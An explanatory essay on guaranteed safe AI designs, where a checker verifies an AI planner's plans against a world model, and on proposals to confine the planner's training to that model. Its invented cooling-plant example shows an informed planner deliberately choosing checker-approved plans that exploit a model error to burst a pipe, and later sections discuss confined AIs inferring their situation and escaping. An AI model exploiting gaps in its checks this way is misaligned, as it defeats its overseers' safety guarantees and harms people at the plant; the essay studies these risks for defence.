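# Confining a planning AI to the knowledge in the world model that checks its plans

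## A planner, its world model and its checker

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of designs for using powerful AI systems without having to trust them. In these designs, the AI system only proposes plans, and a separate system checks each plan against a mathematical description of the world before anyone carries it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general form and begins its case with the weakness of ordinary testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Testing can find particular failures, but passing every test puts no firm limit on the failures that nobody found. A proof covering every situation the mathematical description allows would set such a limit.

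One proposed addition to these designs is to train the planning system only inside the mathematical description of the world, so that it would have no more information about the world than the system that checks its plans.

### The parts

The *planner* is the AI system that proposes plans or control policies. A control policy is a rule that picks each action based on everything observed and done so far. A *world model* is an explicit mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to actions. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *checker*, which Dalrymple and colleagues call the verifier, uses the world model to test whether a plan meets the safety specification, and only plans that pass can proceed.

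In the formal version, a policy π turns a history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set can hold many distributions (a credal set) when the modellers are unsure of the odds, and otherwise has just one. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of π and m, for instance the probability that nobody gets hurt. The checker computes or estimates that number, and the policy passes if it falls within a range people have agreed to permit.

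The checker's only inputs are π and m, so it has access to the real world only through m and no access to what the planner knows. Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach does not depend on how the planner was created. If the checker can establish from the world model that a plan meets the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody can read the planner's inner workings.

Much of the design's appeal is that checking a plan is often easier than making one. The rules of chess are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A proof may be very hard to find but easy to check, and a trustworthy proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would have to understand the world model, the specification and the checker's code, but they wouldn't need to understand how the planner works.

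How much safety this provides depends on the quality of each part, which Dalrymple and colleagues grade on scales. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom of the scale for world models. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law rank higher still. Checkers range from ad hoc tests at level 1 to short, human-readable proofs at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues call for at least level 8, where the checker can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

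The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such systems since 2024. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper" and wanted teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, since everything else would treat them as ground truth. Ammann restated the programme's aims in May 2026, in a document also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had moved £18 million from training AI systems to building tools for formal modelling and proof, and had made cybersecurity its first application. Industrial process control and water operations remain possible uses, as do planning tools whose recommendations carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

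### Guarantees relative to a model

A checker's approval means that the plan meets the safety specification, either certainly or with at least some stated probability, if the world behaves as the world model describes. The proof does not establish that the world behaves this way. Engineers have to assess that through measurement, inspection and judgment.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) makes this point about computer programs. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not predicted. Nobody had proved the system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because proofs relate a program to a model, and there is no comparable theory of how the model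 relates to the world. Every model leaves things out, because one that left nothing out would be too complicated to use. Actions still affect what the model leaves out, as when a doctor injects a drug into a whole patient.

The same boundary appeared in 2026 in software that AI agents had both written and proved correct. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of a widely used compression library, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post, describes how its author used another AI agent to attack the code with about 105 million runs on generated inputs. The runs exposed no memory faults in the verified code, but they did expose two bugs elsewhere: a crash in the module that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory fault in Lean's runtime,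 the underlying software that every Lean proof assumes is correct. The proofs held up, but the bugs were in code that they either assumed was correct or did not cover, and a physical plant involves far more assumptions and uncovered parts than a compression library does.

A *model error* is a point where the world model's prediction differs from what would really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there will be some, and suggest including this uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the checker has proved that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model. Then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent for a plan of 100 steps and about 37 percent for a plan of 1,000.

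The formula needs an ε that holds for the steps the plan takes. An error rate found by comparing predictions with measurements on ordinary days may be far too low for a planner that steers toward unusual conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes how a system trained to score highly in an imperfect model may find behavior that does well in simulation and badly in reality. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

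Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, though writing an assumption down does not reveal that it is false. The second is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must operate in a world predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that an accurate model is possible, and the planner might have such a model while the checker does not.

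People disagree about how much the world model has to cover. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one critic took the case of an AI system that writes software. The checker could never let any code run unless the world model could distinguish safe code from code containing a security hole that no defender yet knows about. The critic thought that drawing this distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system itself has. A defender of the approach answered that the model need only predict the variables that matter for the specification, within the range of outputs that the planner may produce. For example, a good enough model of the human body could show whether a new drug is harmful, even if the AI system that designed the drug knows many things the model leaves out. The critic replied that arbitrary other variables can influence the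 ones that matter. Both have a point, and which of them is right depends on the application. To prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size, engineers don't need to model the earth's climate, but they do need to model the soil.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup if observations stop matching the world model. This helps with errors that can be detected early enough for the backup to act.

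### Where a planner's knowledge comes from

The first stage of training a leading AI system is *pretraining*, in which developers feed a large neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. The aim, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is to instil "a broad base of information and contextual understanding". Developers filter this material but don't choose the facts one by one. A collection drawn from across the internet may well include engineering handbooks, accident reports and complaints about particular makes of valve.

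*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The system tries something, the training process rewards or penalizes the result, and the system changes so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. The reward can come from human judges, an automatic test (such as whether a piece of code works), or a simulation. A world model can serve as the simulation. The planner tries a plan, the world model computes what would follow, and the reward depends on the computed outcome.

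ARIA's original design used both stages. Dalrymple proposed adapting a powerful pretrained system, by reinforcement learning or other methods, into a controller for the task. Such a planner retains whatever it learned in pretraining, while the world model contains only what its builders put there.

### A valve that sticks

In this invented example, a planner runs the cooling network of an industrial plant. Each plan is a schedule of pump speeds and valve settings, and the safety specification requires that no pipe burst. In the world model, one valve works reliably at any pressure up to 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The real valve sticks under some combinations of cold and pressure within that range. The engineers left this out of the model because they do not know about it.

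The checker accepts 1,000 plans. About 10 of them would put the real valve into one of the bad combinations and burst a pipe. The checker's reasoning is still correct, because all 1,000 plans are safe according to the world model.

If the planner knows nothing about the sticking valve and chooses among the accepted plans in a way unrelated to the fault, the chance that its choice bursts a pipe is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. No plant operator would be happy with that risk, but engineers are used to risks of this kind. The bad plans come up by chance, and the first burst or near miss gives engineers a reason to inspect the valve and correct the model.

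Now suppose the planner does know, perhaps because an old maintenance report was in its pretraining data. The plans, the world model and the checker are unchanged. If a burst pipe would serve the planner's goal, it can propose one of the ten bad plans every time, which raises the chance of a burst from 1 percent to 100 percent. It could also pick one of the ten in which the pipe bursts too soon after the valve sticks for any backup to help. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a recurring gap between what designers specify and what they intend. Because of that gap, a burst could serve the goal of a planner with no malice. For example, a planner that aims only to cut the plant's energy use might benefit from a burst that forced the operators to shut down half the network.

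A planner with the same knowledge but the goal of protecting the pipes would avoid all ten bad plans, reducing the chance of a burst to zero. But both planners' plans pass the check, so passing it does not distinguish the protective planner from the destructive one. Guaranteed safe AI is meant for planners whose goals nobody can be sure of, so its designers cannot assume that the planner is protective.

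An *informed planner* has information about the world that the world model lacks. *Informed exploitation* occurs when the planner uses information about where the model is wrong to pick a plan that passes the check. A planner can also do harm without such information. If running the network cold and at high pressure happens to score well in the world model, a planner that looks for high scores may drift toward the ten bad plans without any information that they are bad. This is *uninformed exploitation*. The 1 percent figure therefore holds only while the planner's choice is unconnected with the fault.

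Engineers could change the world model to allow for the valve sticking at any time (a step toward what specialists call a sound model), but the checker would then reject many good plans. Or they could change the planner. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for the narrower job of writing proofs. They say that an AI system that deals only with a theorem prover, and has seen only mathematics and computer science, would have no significant knowledge of the world outside those fields. A planner for a cooling network, however, needs knowledge of pumps, pressure and cold. Could engineers train it on what the world model contains about those subjects, yet make it unable to learn that the valve can stick?

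## The proposal: train the planner only inside the world model

One way to attempt this is to have the planner learn only from the world model. It would start as an untrained network, try out plans in the model and improve according to how well they scored. David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, described such a design in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He called it an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that his ARIA thesis had made most of it out of date. The thesis instead starts from a pretrained system, so the planner's knowledge no longer comes only from the world model.

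### The Open Agency Architecture

The draft separates three jobs that a single large network might otherwise do together: learning about the world and what people want, planning, and acting. Dalrymple's precedent is MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which plans its moves inside a model of the game that it learned from play. MuZero's training did nothing to make that model readable. Dalrymple wanted a world model that people understand as well as they understand existing science, and acknowledged that this was more speculative.

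AI services called modellers would write most of the world model, extending it piece by piece from real-world data and human ideas. The experts' job would be closer to reviewing code than to writing it. A version-control system would record each edit, who had approved it, and where reviewers deferred to one another or agreed to disagree. Some modellers would look for mistakes by generating scenarios that the model allows but that people would find very surprising. At the cooling plant, such a service might show the engineers a cold night on which the valve opens smoothly at high pressure. A fitter who had struggled with that valve would object, and the engineers would correct the model, but the mistake would go unnoticed if nobody reviewing the scenario knew about the fault.

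Other services, called elicitors, would help people express what they want in the model's formal language. Some elicitors would search for outcomes that satisfy the current wording but that people would strongly disapprove of.

The planner then learns by model-based reinforcement learning, practising on runs from a verified simulator. Where the world model leaves several outcomes open, the simulator makes the runs pessimistic by searching for outcomes in which the current policy goes wrong. It uses branch and bound, a method that divides the possibilities into regions, computes a limit on how bad things could get in each, and sets aside any region that cannot contain the worst case. Other AI systems suggest which regions to examine first. Poor suggestions waste computing time but cannot make the limits wrong.

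This pessimism covers only the uncertainties that somebody has written into the model. If the engineers gave the outside temperature as a range, the simulator will try the coldest night in that range, but it will never try a sticking valve, because the model does not allow for one.

Training produces several policies that weight people's aims differently. A bargaining procedure selects one, and the stakeholders compare its predicted effects with what would probably happen without it before they decide whether to use it. The chosen policy then works at a high level and passes detailed tasks to controllers that run for a short, fixed time.

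The confinement appears in a footnote about tampering with sensors. Dalrymple writes that checking against the world model already rules out such tampering, and adds that this model is "the sole source of information for the central model-based RL optimizer", meaning the planner. This restriction would defend against informed exploitation, since a planner that learns only from the model has never seen an old maintenance report. Dalrymple does not present it as such a defence in the footnote.

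The restriction applies only to the planner. Modellers need scientific papers, measurements and maintenance reports to do their work, so the architecture contains well-informed AI systems and depends on keeping their knowledge out of the planning. Dalrymple thought that careful design and large numbers of separate systems could make collusion among these systems very unlikely.

If the world model were built as planned, a planner confined to it would have more formal science at its disposal than any engineer. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, describes a model that starts at quantum chemistry and works upward, drawing on a review of some two million scientific papers. By their account, Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One commenter found that estimate very implausible.

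In *Side-channels*, a short post from December 2022, Dalrymple argues that engineers can keep an AI system inside a computer from learning particular facts about the outside world if they meet two conditions. First, the training inputs should be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds with a different chemistry had built the AI. Second, the computer needs fairly basic isolation, with no clock, no network, no source of randomness, and memory that corrects its own errors. He doubted that either condition would be met by default.

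A world model of a cooling network fails the octopus test for water and steel, but this does no harm because the planner is supposed to learn about them. The test has to hold for facts the model omits, such as whether the real valve sticks. Everything that reaches the planner in training should be just as likely whether or not it does.

### Factoring through human understanding

A reader of Dalrymple's draft objected to relying on people to vet every change to the world model, worrying that a useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it. Dalrymple replied that people need not understand everything the network has learned, as long as the part they do not understand does not influence the plan. He called this "factoring learned information through human understanding".

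In his notation, L stands for learning, H for human understanding and W for the world. Usually an AI system goes straight from what it has learned to large effects on the world, a single step e from L to W. Dalrymple would replace that step with two:

L → H → W

The first arrow, f, turns what AI systems have learned into a world model that people fully understand. The second, g, turns that world model into plans and their effects. Because L is larger than H, f cannot preserve everything the modellers learn, and people discard the rest before planning begins.

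He thought this was feasible for world models but not for policies, because even in Go the best play can be far better than anything people understand.

The scheme works only if the planner has no other way to learn. A planner pretrained on the internet would carry knowledge from L to W without passing it through H. However carefully the reviewers checked the world model, it would no longer limit what the planner acts on. This is a stronger reason for confinement than the one in the footnote.

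Factoring can also create model errors. Suppose an AI modeller studying the plant's records finds the exact rule for when the valve sticks, but the rule involves fifteen variables and no engineer can make sense of it. The reviewers drop the rule, which leaves the world model wrong about something the modeller had got right. They could keep a cruder statement they understand, such as "this valve may stick in cold weather", but would lose some good plans. If they keep nothing, the 1 percent risk remains even with a confined planner.

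How much people would have to throw away depends on how much new science the task needs. Another commenter thought the central problem was to build a system that gains a lot of understanding people don't already have. Dalrymple answered that the modelling stage would mostly consolidate science people already understand, and that the faster-than-human ingenuity would go into engineering, at the planning stage. That is believable for a cooling network, where the parts are familiar and the difficulty is running them all together, but much less so for a new drug, whose effects may depend on biology nobody has worked out. Dalrymple later made the same distinction in the ARIA thesis, asking for early applications that were "known in principle" and so excluding those where the main difficulty was a lack of settled science.

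Dalrymple also expected that if any of the draft's main assumptions failed, the failure would show before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". He is right about cases where nobody can finish the model or find a proof. But a finished model that everyone understands can still leave out the sticking valve, and that omission may not show before deployment.

### From a confined planner to a pretrained one

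The restriction began to loosen within months. In Kolly and Segerie's April 2023 account, pretrained language models supply first ideas for the policy search. These ideas set the starting state of a neural network, and reinforcement learning then trains the network inside the world model. Kolly and Segerie mark both components as not essential, but their main criticisms of the plan include the limits of reinforcement learning. For instance, MuZero could not cope well with Stratego, a board game in which the players hide the identity of their pieces. They conclude that help from language models "might be required to bootstrap the training process", but find it unclear how to combine such help with the reliability the plan needs.

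Even a little help of this kind opens a gap in the confinement, because the ideas come from outside the world model. Suppose the language model has learned the contents of the old maintenance report and tends to suggest schedules with the combinations of cold and pressure in which the valve sticks. Training in the world model need not remove that tendency. Reinforcement learning corrects only what the score penalizes, and because the world model predicts no burst pipe, it need not score the ten bad plans any lower than the others. The size of the gap depends on how much information the ideas can convey, and a few short hints convey far less than a pretrained network contains.

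By August 2023 Dalrymple was putting more weight on isolation. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, the planner runs in a sealed computing environment that engineers have proved secure. Execution is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same run, which stops information from leaking in through channels such as hardware timing. In case the planner works out its situation and tries to escape, he would also limit the complexity of the plans it can send out. The isolation controls what reaches the planner while it runs, but not what it knew at the start.

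The 2024 thesis no longer includes the confined planner. Dalrymple would build all three AI components from pretrained frontier models: one writes the world model, one searches for proofs, and one becomes the controller. Engineers would "fork" a frontier model, copying it and training the copies for different jobs. If the modeller and the planner are copies of the same system, they start with the same knowledge. When the reviewers drop the fifteen-variable rule from the world model, a planner that learned the rule in pretraining still has it.

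The thesis suggests several ways to train the controller, all of which target its actions rather than its knowledge. Probabilistic shielding, for example, excludes from training any action that the checker would reject. It would not exclude any of the ten bad plans at the cooling plant, because the checker permits them all.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues published in the same year likewise sets no limit on the planner's knowledge. It instead requires the world model to cover every possible future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, to overstate the range of possibilities.

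Dalrymple had practical reasons to make the change. He promises a way to safeguard any frontier AI system, and those systems come pretrained. The world models in the thesis are also much narrower than the one in the 2022 draft, covering a power grid or a supply chain instead of most of science. A planner trained only inside a model of a power grid would have had little chance to learn general skills.

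### Simulated and invented worlds

Others have proposed limiting what an AI system learns for different reasons. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes raising AI agents in simulated worlds to find out how they treat one another. The simplest world could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would look like Minecraft and eventually like a photorealistic film. Most would be fantasy settings with magic in place of technology. The agents would spend their whole lives in these worlds and lack even the concept of a computer. In one scenario, the agent that wins great power must choose between keeping it at the expense of all the others and giving up its own life to bring them back.

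Cannell restricts what agents know, partly to contain them and partly to keep the test valid. An agent that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well whatever its values are. He also worries about religion, because agents that expect judgment in an afterlife would have the same reason.

These worlds serve mainly to test designs. Developers learn which kinds of agent turn out altruistic, and can then build and scale up such agents for the real world, with real-world knowledge. Cannell can therefore say that the exact physics of the simulation hardly matters. Exact physics matters a great deal for Dalrymple's planner, because people intend to carry out the plan it finds. Cannell drew much the same contrast in a comment on Dalrymple's draft, saying that his own simulations are for safely training and evaluating designs, whereas Dalrymple uses the world model more directly, for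 planning.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *We Should Train Frontier AIs on a Synthetic World, Not Ours* (2026), goes further and proposes training the most capable models on an invented world. Current AI systems would write a complete, self-consistent body of text about a world quite unlike the real one, and the new model would learn only from that text. The aim is to keep the model from learning that it is an AI system in a laboratory, who its operators are, and what it would find if it escaped. The post raises the concern that statistical traces of the real world might survive in the text. For practical work, people would give the model the few real facts that each task required. The model might plan well from such a short briefing, but it would have learned nothing about real pumps beforehand, whereas Dalrymple's planner would have practised on an accurate description of them.

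The post's author also answers an objection that applies to Dalrymple's design. Knowledge is connected, so an intelligent system that learned all of physics except relativity would keep running into inconsistencies and might reconstruct the missing theory from them. The author replies that the proposal replaces the whole picture of the world rather than removing one fact from a true picture, and that gaps in an invented world do not point to anything real. Dalrymple cannot give that reply, because his world model is meant to be true as far as it goes, and a gap in a true description may hint at what is missing. He expected to have to patch some holes where an AI system could deduce from the model's best theory that the real dynamics must be different, but his intuition was that there are not many, because the known data do not settle most open questions in physics.

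## What a planner trained only in the model can know about the world

Whether a gap in the world model reveals anything to the planner depends on what information the planner receives during training and how much it can infer from that information. Information theory sets a firm limit on what the planner receives. Limiting what it can infer is much harder, and people disagree about how much a strong reasoner could work out.

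### The argument for confinement

Let R be the facts about the real world, W the finished world model, and θ the planner's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the planner does. At the cooling plant, R includes the conditions in which the valve sticks. Each of the three could have turned out differently, since the engineers might have bought another valve or written another model, and training usually involves some chance.

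R influences W, because the engineers measure the plant and write down what they find. W influences θ, because the planner practises in the model. If the confinement is perfect, R affects θ in no other way:

R → W → θ

This is a Markov chain, so θ and R are statistically independent given W. Even an ideal reasoner who had read the whole world model would learn nothing more about the valve by studying the planner.

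Mutual information puts this in numbers. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, give the standard definitions. The entropy H(Y) is the number of bits it takes, on average, to record the value of Y. The mutual information of Y and Z is

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + H(Z) − H(Y,Z)

or roughly the number of bits the two have in common. It is zero exactly when they are independent. The conditional form I(θ;R|W) counts what θ and R share beyond what W already provides. For a confined planner,

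I(θ;R|W) = 0 and I(θ;R) ≤ I(W;R)

The equation restates the independence. The inequality means that the planner cannot carry more information about the world than the model does. Mathematicians call it the data processing inequality, and Bassily and colleagues prove it by adding up, in two different orders, the information that W and θ together carry about R:

I(W;R) + I(θ;R|W) = I(θ;R) + I(W;R|θ)

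The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(θ;R) is at most I(W;R).

Suppose the engineers divide the valve's working range into 100 combinations of temperature and pressure. Each of the 1,000 accepted plans takes the valve through one combination, with ten plans for each, and the real valve sticks in just one. Given the model, each combination is equally likely to be the one where the valve sticks. Now imagine 100 plants with identical world models, each with a valve that sticks in a different combination. If the engineers run the same training program with the same random numbers at every plant, they get 100 identical planners. These all propose the same plan, which bursts a pipe at exactly one plant.

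The risk is therefore 1 percent even if the planner's goal is to burst a pipe, whereas an informed planner with that goal would succeed every time.

This argument works only if the 1 percent holds for each accepted plan separately, given everything in the model, and not just on average. Suppose the model records that engineers tested the valve in 98 of the combinations and found no fault. The fault must then lie in one of the other two. A planner without any outside information could choose a plan with a 50 percent chance of bursting a pipe, even though the average over all 1,000 plans would still be 1 percent.

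Plans that react to sensor readings need similar care, because the Markov chain describes only training, and a running policy receives readings from the real plant. A policy that tries 50 combinations in turn has a 50 percent chance of trying the bad one, and the checker would accept it because the valve works in all 50 in the model.

The engineers also cannot calculate the 1 percent if they have never thought of the fault. Confinement guarantees only that the planner will do no worse than the riskiest plan the checker accepts, where risk is what an ideal reasoner would assign after reading the model. If some accepted plan is very risky by that measure, the guarantee offers little protection.

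### What a small leak can do

Confinement in practice may let a little through, for instance if engineers adjust the training after seeing how an earlier planner did at the real plant. Suppose a message of b bits about the plant reaches the planner. There are 2ᵇ possible messages, and for each one there is some plan that the planner would propose. It does harm only if the plan for the message it actually gets is harmful, so the chance of harm is no more than the chance that at least one of those 2ᵇ plans is harmful. By a rule called the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If no accepted plan has more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful, given the model, then

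chance of harm ≤ 2ᵇ × 1%

Every leaked bit doubles the limit.

| Bits leaked | Limit if each plan starts at 1 in 100 | Limit if each plan starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.0008% |
| 6 | 64% | 0.0064% |
| 7 | none | 0.013% |
| 10 | none | 0.1% |
| 20 | none | none |

In the valve example, a planner can reach the limit exactly. With three bits, someone who knew the fault could sort the 100 combinations into eight groups and tell the planner which group contains the bad one. The planner would then pick a combination from that group at random, and its overall chance of hitting the bad one would be 8 percent. Seven bits allow 128 different labels, enough to give each combination its own.

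Seven bits is less than the eight that one letter of English text takes in the usual computer encoding, and an old maintenance report would take many thousands. Cutting the starting risk by a factor of a thousand allows only about ten more bits, so no realistic starting risk would make the formula useful for a planner that had read a sample of the internet.

The formula gives the worst case, in which every bit concerns the fault and the planner's goal is to do harm. A leaked message about the colour of the pumps would make no difference, but engineers who don't know about the fault cannot tell which messages concern it, so they have to count every bit.

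*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) contains the same argument in another setting. Statisticians who test many ideas on one dataset risk mistaking flukes for real patterns, and each result they see can steer the next test toward a fluke. If the earlier results fit into k bits, they multiply the chance of a misleading later result by at most 2ᵏ. In the paper, these factors multiply when results arrive one after another and each may depend on those before it. For a planner, ten leaks of one bit each can therefore do as much damage as one leak of ten bits. A "yes" or "no" from the real plant after each of ten rounds of training would raise the limit about a thousandfold.

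The leak should be measured by the longest message that could get through, because the average amount of information can understate the risk. Suppose that one time in ten, at random, the planner learns exactly where the valve sticks, and otherwise it learns nothing. The exact combination is worth about 6.6 bits, so the leak averages 0.66 bits. With 0.66 bits, the doubling formula gives a risk of at most 1.6 percent. The true risk is 10.9 percent, because the planner is certain to succeed in a tenth of cases and has a 1 percent chance in the rest.

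Bassily and colleagues prove a different limit that does hold for averages. If I is the average information leaked and α is the highest risk of any single plan, the chance of harm is at most (I + 1) / log₂(1/α). In this example the limit is about 25 percent. It is still 15 percent with no leak (I = 0), so it is too crude to show that a tiny leak is safe.

### Information and usable knowledge

All of these results treat information as if whoever holds it had unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how misleading this can be with a coded message intercepted from an opponent. The message is useless to anyone who cannot break the code, but by the standard definition it carries as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could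 decode it.

They propose a measure called V-information, where V is the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Hᵥ(Y|X) is the average surprise the observer is left with when predicting Y from X by the best rule in V, and Hᵥ(Y) is the same without X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a limited V, decoding the message raises the usable information from almost nothing to a great deal. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) treats it as consistent with the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is more helpful here because training cannot add facts about the world to those in W, but it can turn facts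 that were hard to extract from W into knowledge the planner can act on.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the measure to what one source adds to another. Applied to a confined planner, their formula is

Iᵥ(θ → R | W) = Hᵥ(R|W) − Hᵥ(R|W,θ)

with V now standing for the prediction rules that the checker can run. This can be well above zero even though I(θ;R|W) is exactly zero. So confinement does not ensure that the planner knows no more than its checker in any practical sense. It ensures only that an ideal reasoner with the world model could have worked out anything the planner knows about the world.

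DeepMind's AlphaZero is an example of how much training can add in this way. It became better at chess than any human without seeing a human game. Its only sources were the rules of chess and its training method, both of which are short, yet its trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero learned almost nothing by the standard definitions of information, and defines a quantity, epiplexity, that measures what it did learn. The epiplexity of some data is the length of a particular program. Among all the programs that can predict the data within a fixed amount of computing time, it is the one for which the length of the program plus the length of the data, once compressed with its help, is smallest. The compressed data is what looks random to an observer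 with that much computing time.

Experiments with cellular automata show that equally simple rules can differ greatly in how much a model can learn from them. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that change at every step according to one short rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps under three equally simple rules. One rule produced regular patterns, which had little to learn and which the models soon predicted perfectly. Another produced what looked like pure noise, and the models made no progress. Under the third, the models kept improving as computing time increased and learned a lot of structure. The length of a world model's text therefore sets no useful limit on how much a planner can learn by practising in it.

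But the checker has the world model too. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, describes a risk model that learns about financial crises from many examples produced by a simulator. If the risk model also receives the simulator's code, it may have much less left to learn from the examples, because it could run the code itself. Likewise, a checker that holds W can compute what any given plan would do in the model, even if it could never have found that plan itself. Most of what the planner learns beyond the checker is skill at finding plans, which is the reason to build a planner.

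Whether this skill is dangerous depends on how the checker works. Closing a valve quickly sends a pressure wave along the pipe, and closing several valves in a certain rhythm could combine their waves until the pipe bursts. Suppose the equations in the world model imply this but no engineer has thought of it. A planner that has practised on millions of schedules may have found the rhythm. A checker that tests each plan under a few hundred sampled conditions could miss the burst, but one that requires a proof for all conditions would not approve the plan, because the plan breaks the specification within the model and so no valid proof exists. If the checker requires proof, then, even a planner that reasons better than the checker cannot use an overlooked consequence of the model to get a plan approved that breaks the specification within the model.

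Proving a plan safe in the world model offers no protection when the planner works out that the model is wrong. Suppose the model assumes that a valve opens on command at any pressure up to 10 bar. The model also includes a separate calculation of small leaks, which covers how the valve's rubber seal stiffens in the cold, and a parts list that gives the strength of the motor that turns the valve. From these facts, a good enough reasoner could conclude that the real motor will be too weak on a cold night at high pressure. In the model, the valve still opens because the equations don't connect the seal's stiffness to the valve's movement, so the checker correctly proves that a plan that relies on the valve is safe according to the model.

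The Markov chain holds here because the planner used only W. The 1 percent figure was wrong. An ideal reasoner who had read W would have estimated a far higher risk for the cold combinations, but the engineers did not notice because they had never done the calculation.

Training in the model gives the planner little reason to consider what the model leaves out. Every score comes from a world in which the valve never sticks, and a planner trained only on pump schedules may have no notion of a real plant that differs from the model. This ignorance is an advantage of confinement, but it comes from the narrow training and would shrink if the planner became a strong general reasoner.

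### Inferring reality from a partial model

The best-known case for expecting a great deal from such reasoning is a story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern of bright and dim that delivers about four million bits over about a month and a half, then stops. Scientists study the bits for ten years before the next batch arrives. They conclude that the bits form pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the third picture they have worked out most of that world's physics. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show new students only the first 32 rows of a picture and test the students' theories on the other 224.

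The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are running the human world as a simulation. Within three of the senders' days, people learn their psychology, talk their way onto the internet in the senders' world and build machines there. The senders never suspect anything. The humans are in the position of a confined AI system.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite. He accepts a limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

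A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that endlessly many laws would fit three frames. A webcam shows two apples falling side by side at the same rate but doesn't show them pulling toward each other, which on its face is evidence against Newton's theory that all masses attract. The pull between the apples is billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force, and an experiment like that doesn't happen by accident. More frames would soon stop helping, because the two-thousandth would add almost nothing to the earlier ones. Titotal also included pictures of an apple and some grass in the post, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics made without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

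Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says that the right theory would be under consideration, while titotal denies that an ideal reasoner would have good grounds to believe it. Titotal has the stronger argument on this point, because a hypothesis is useful to a planner that intends harm only if it raises the chance of picking a harmful plan, and a hypothesis listed with thousands of others would hardly do so.

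A world model is a much richer source of information than a webcam, however. It contains the results of the experiments that titotal says every reasoner needs, but not the results of experiments that nobody ran or that the engineers left out.

Dalrymple expected few exploitable gaps of this kind, because known data do not settle most open questions in physics. Commenting as davidad on his 2022 draft, he added that this should hold even for reasoners with enormous computing power, and perhaps for one with unlimited power. His benchmark was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates those weights on the evidence, which would take infinite computing power. If Dalrymple is right, even a reasoner close to this ideal could read the whole world model and still not know which of many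 possible laws held beyond it. In the earlier argument's terms, the risk of each plan given W would stay low however clever the planner was.

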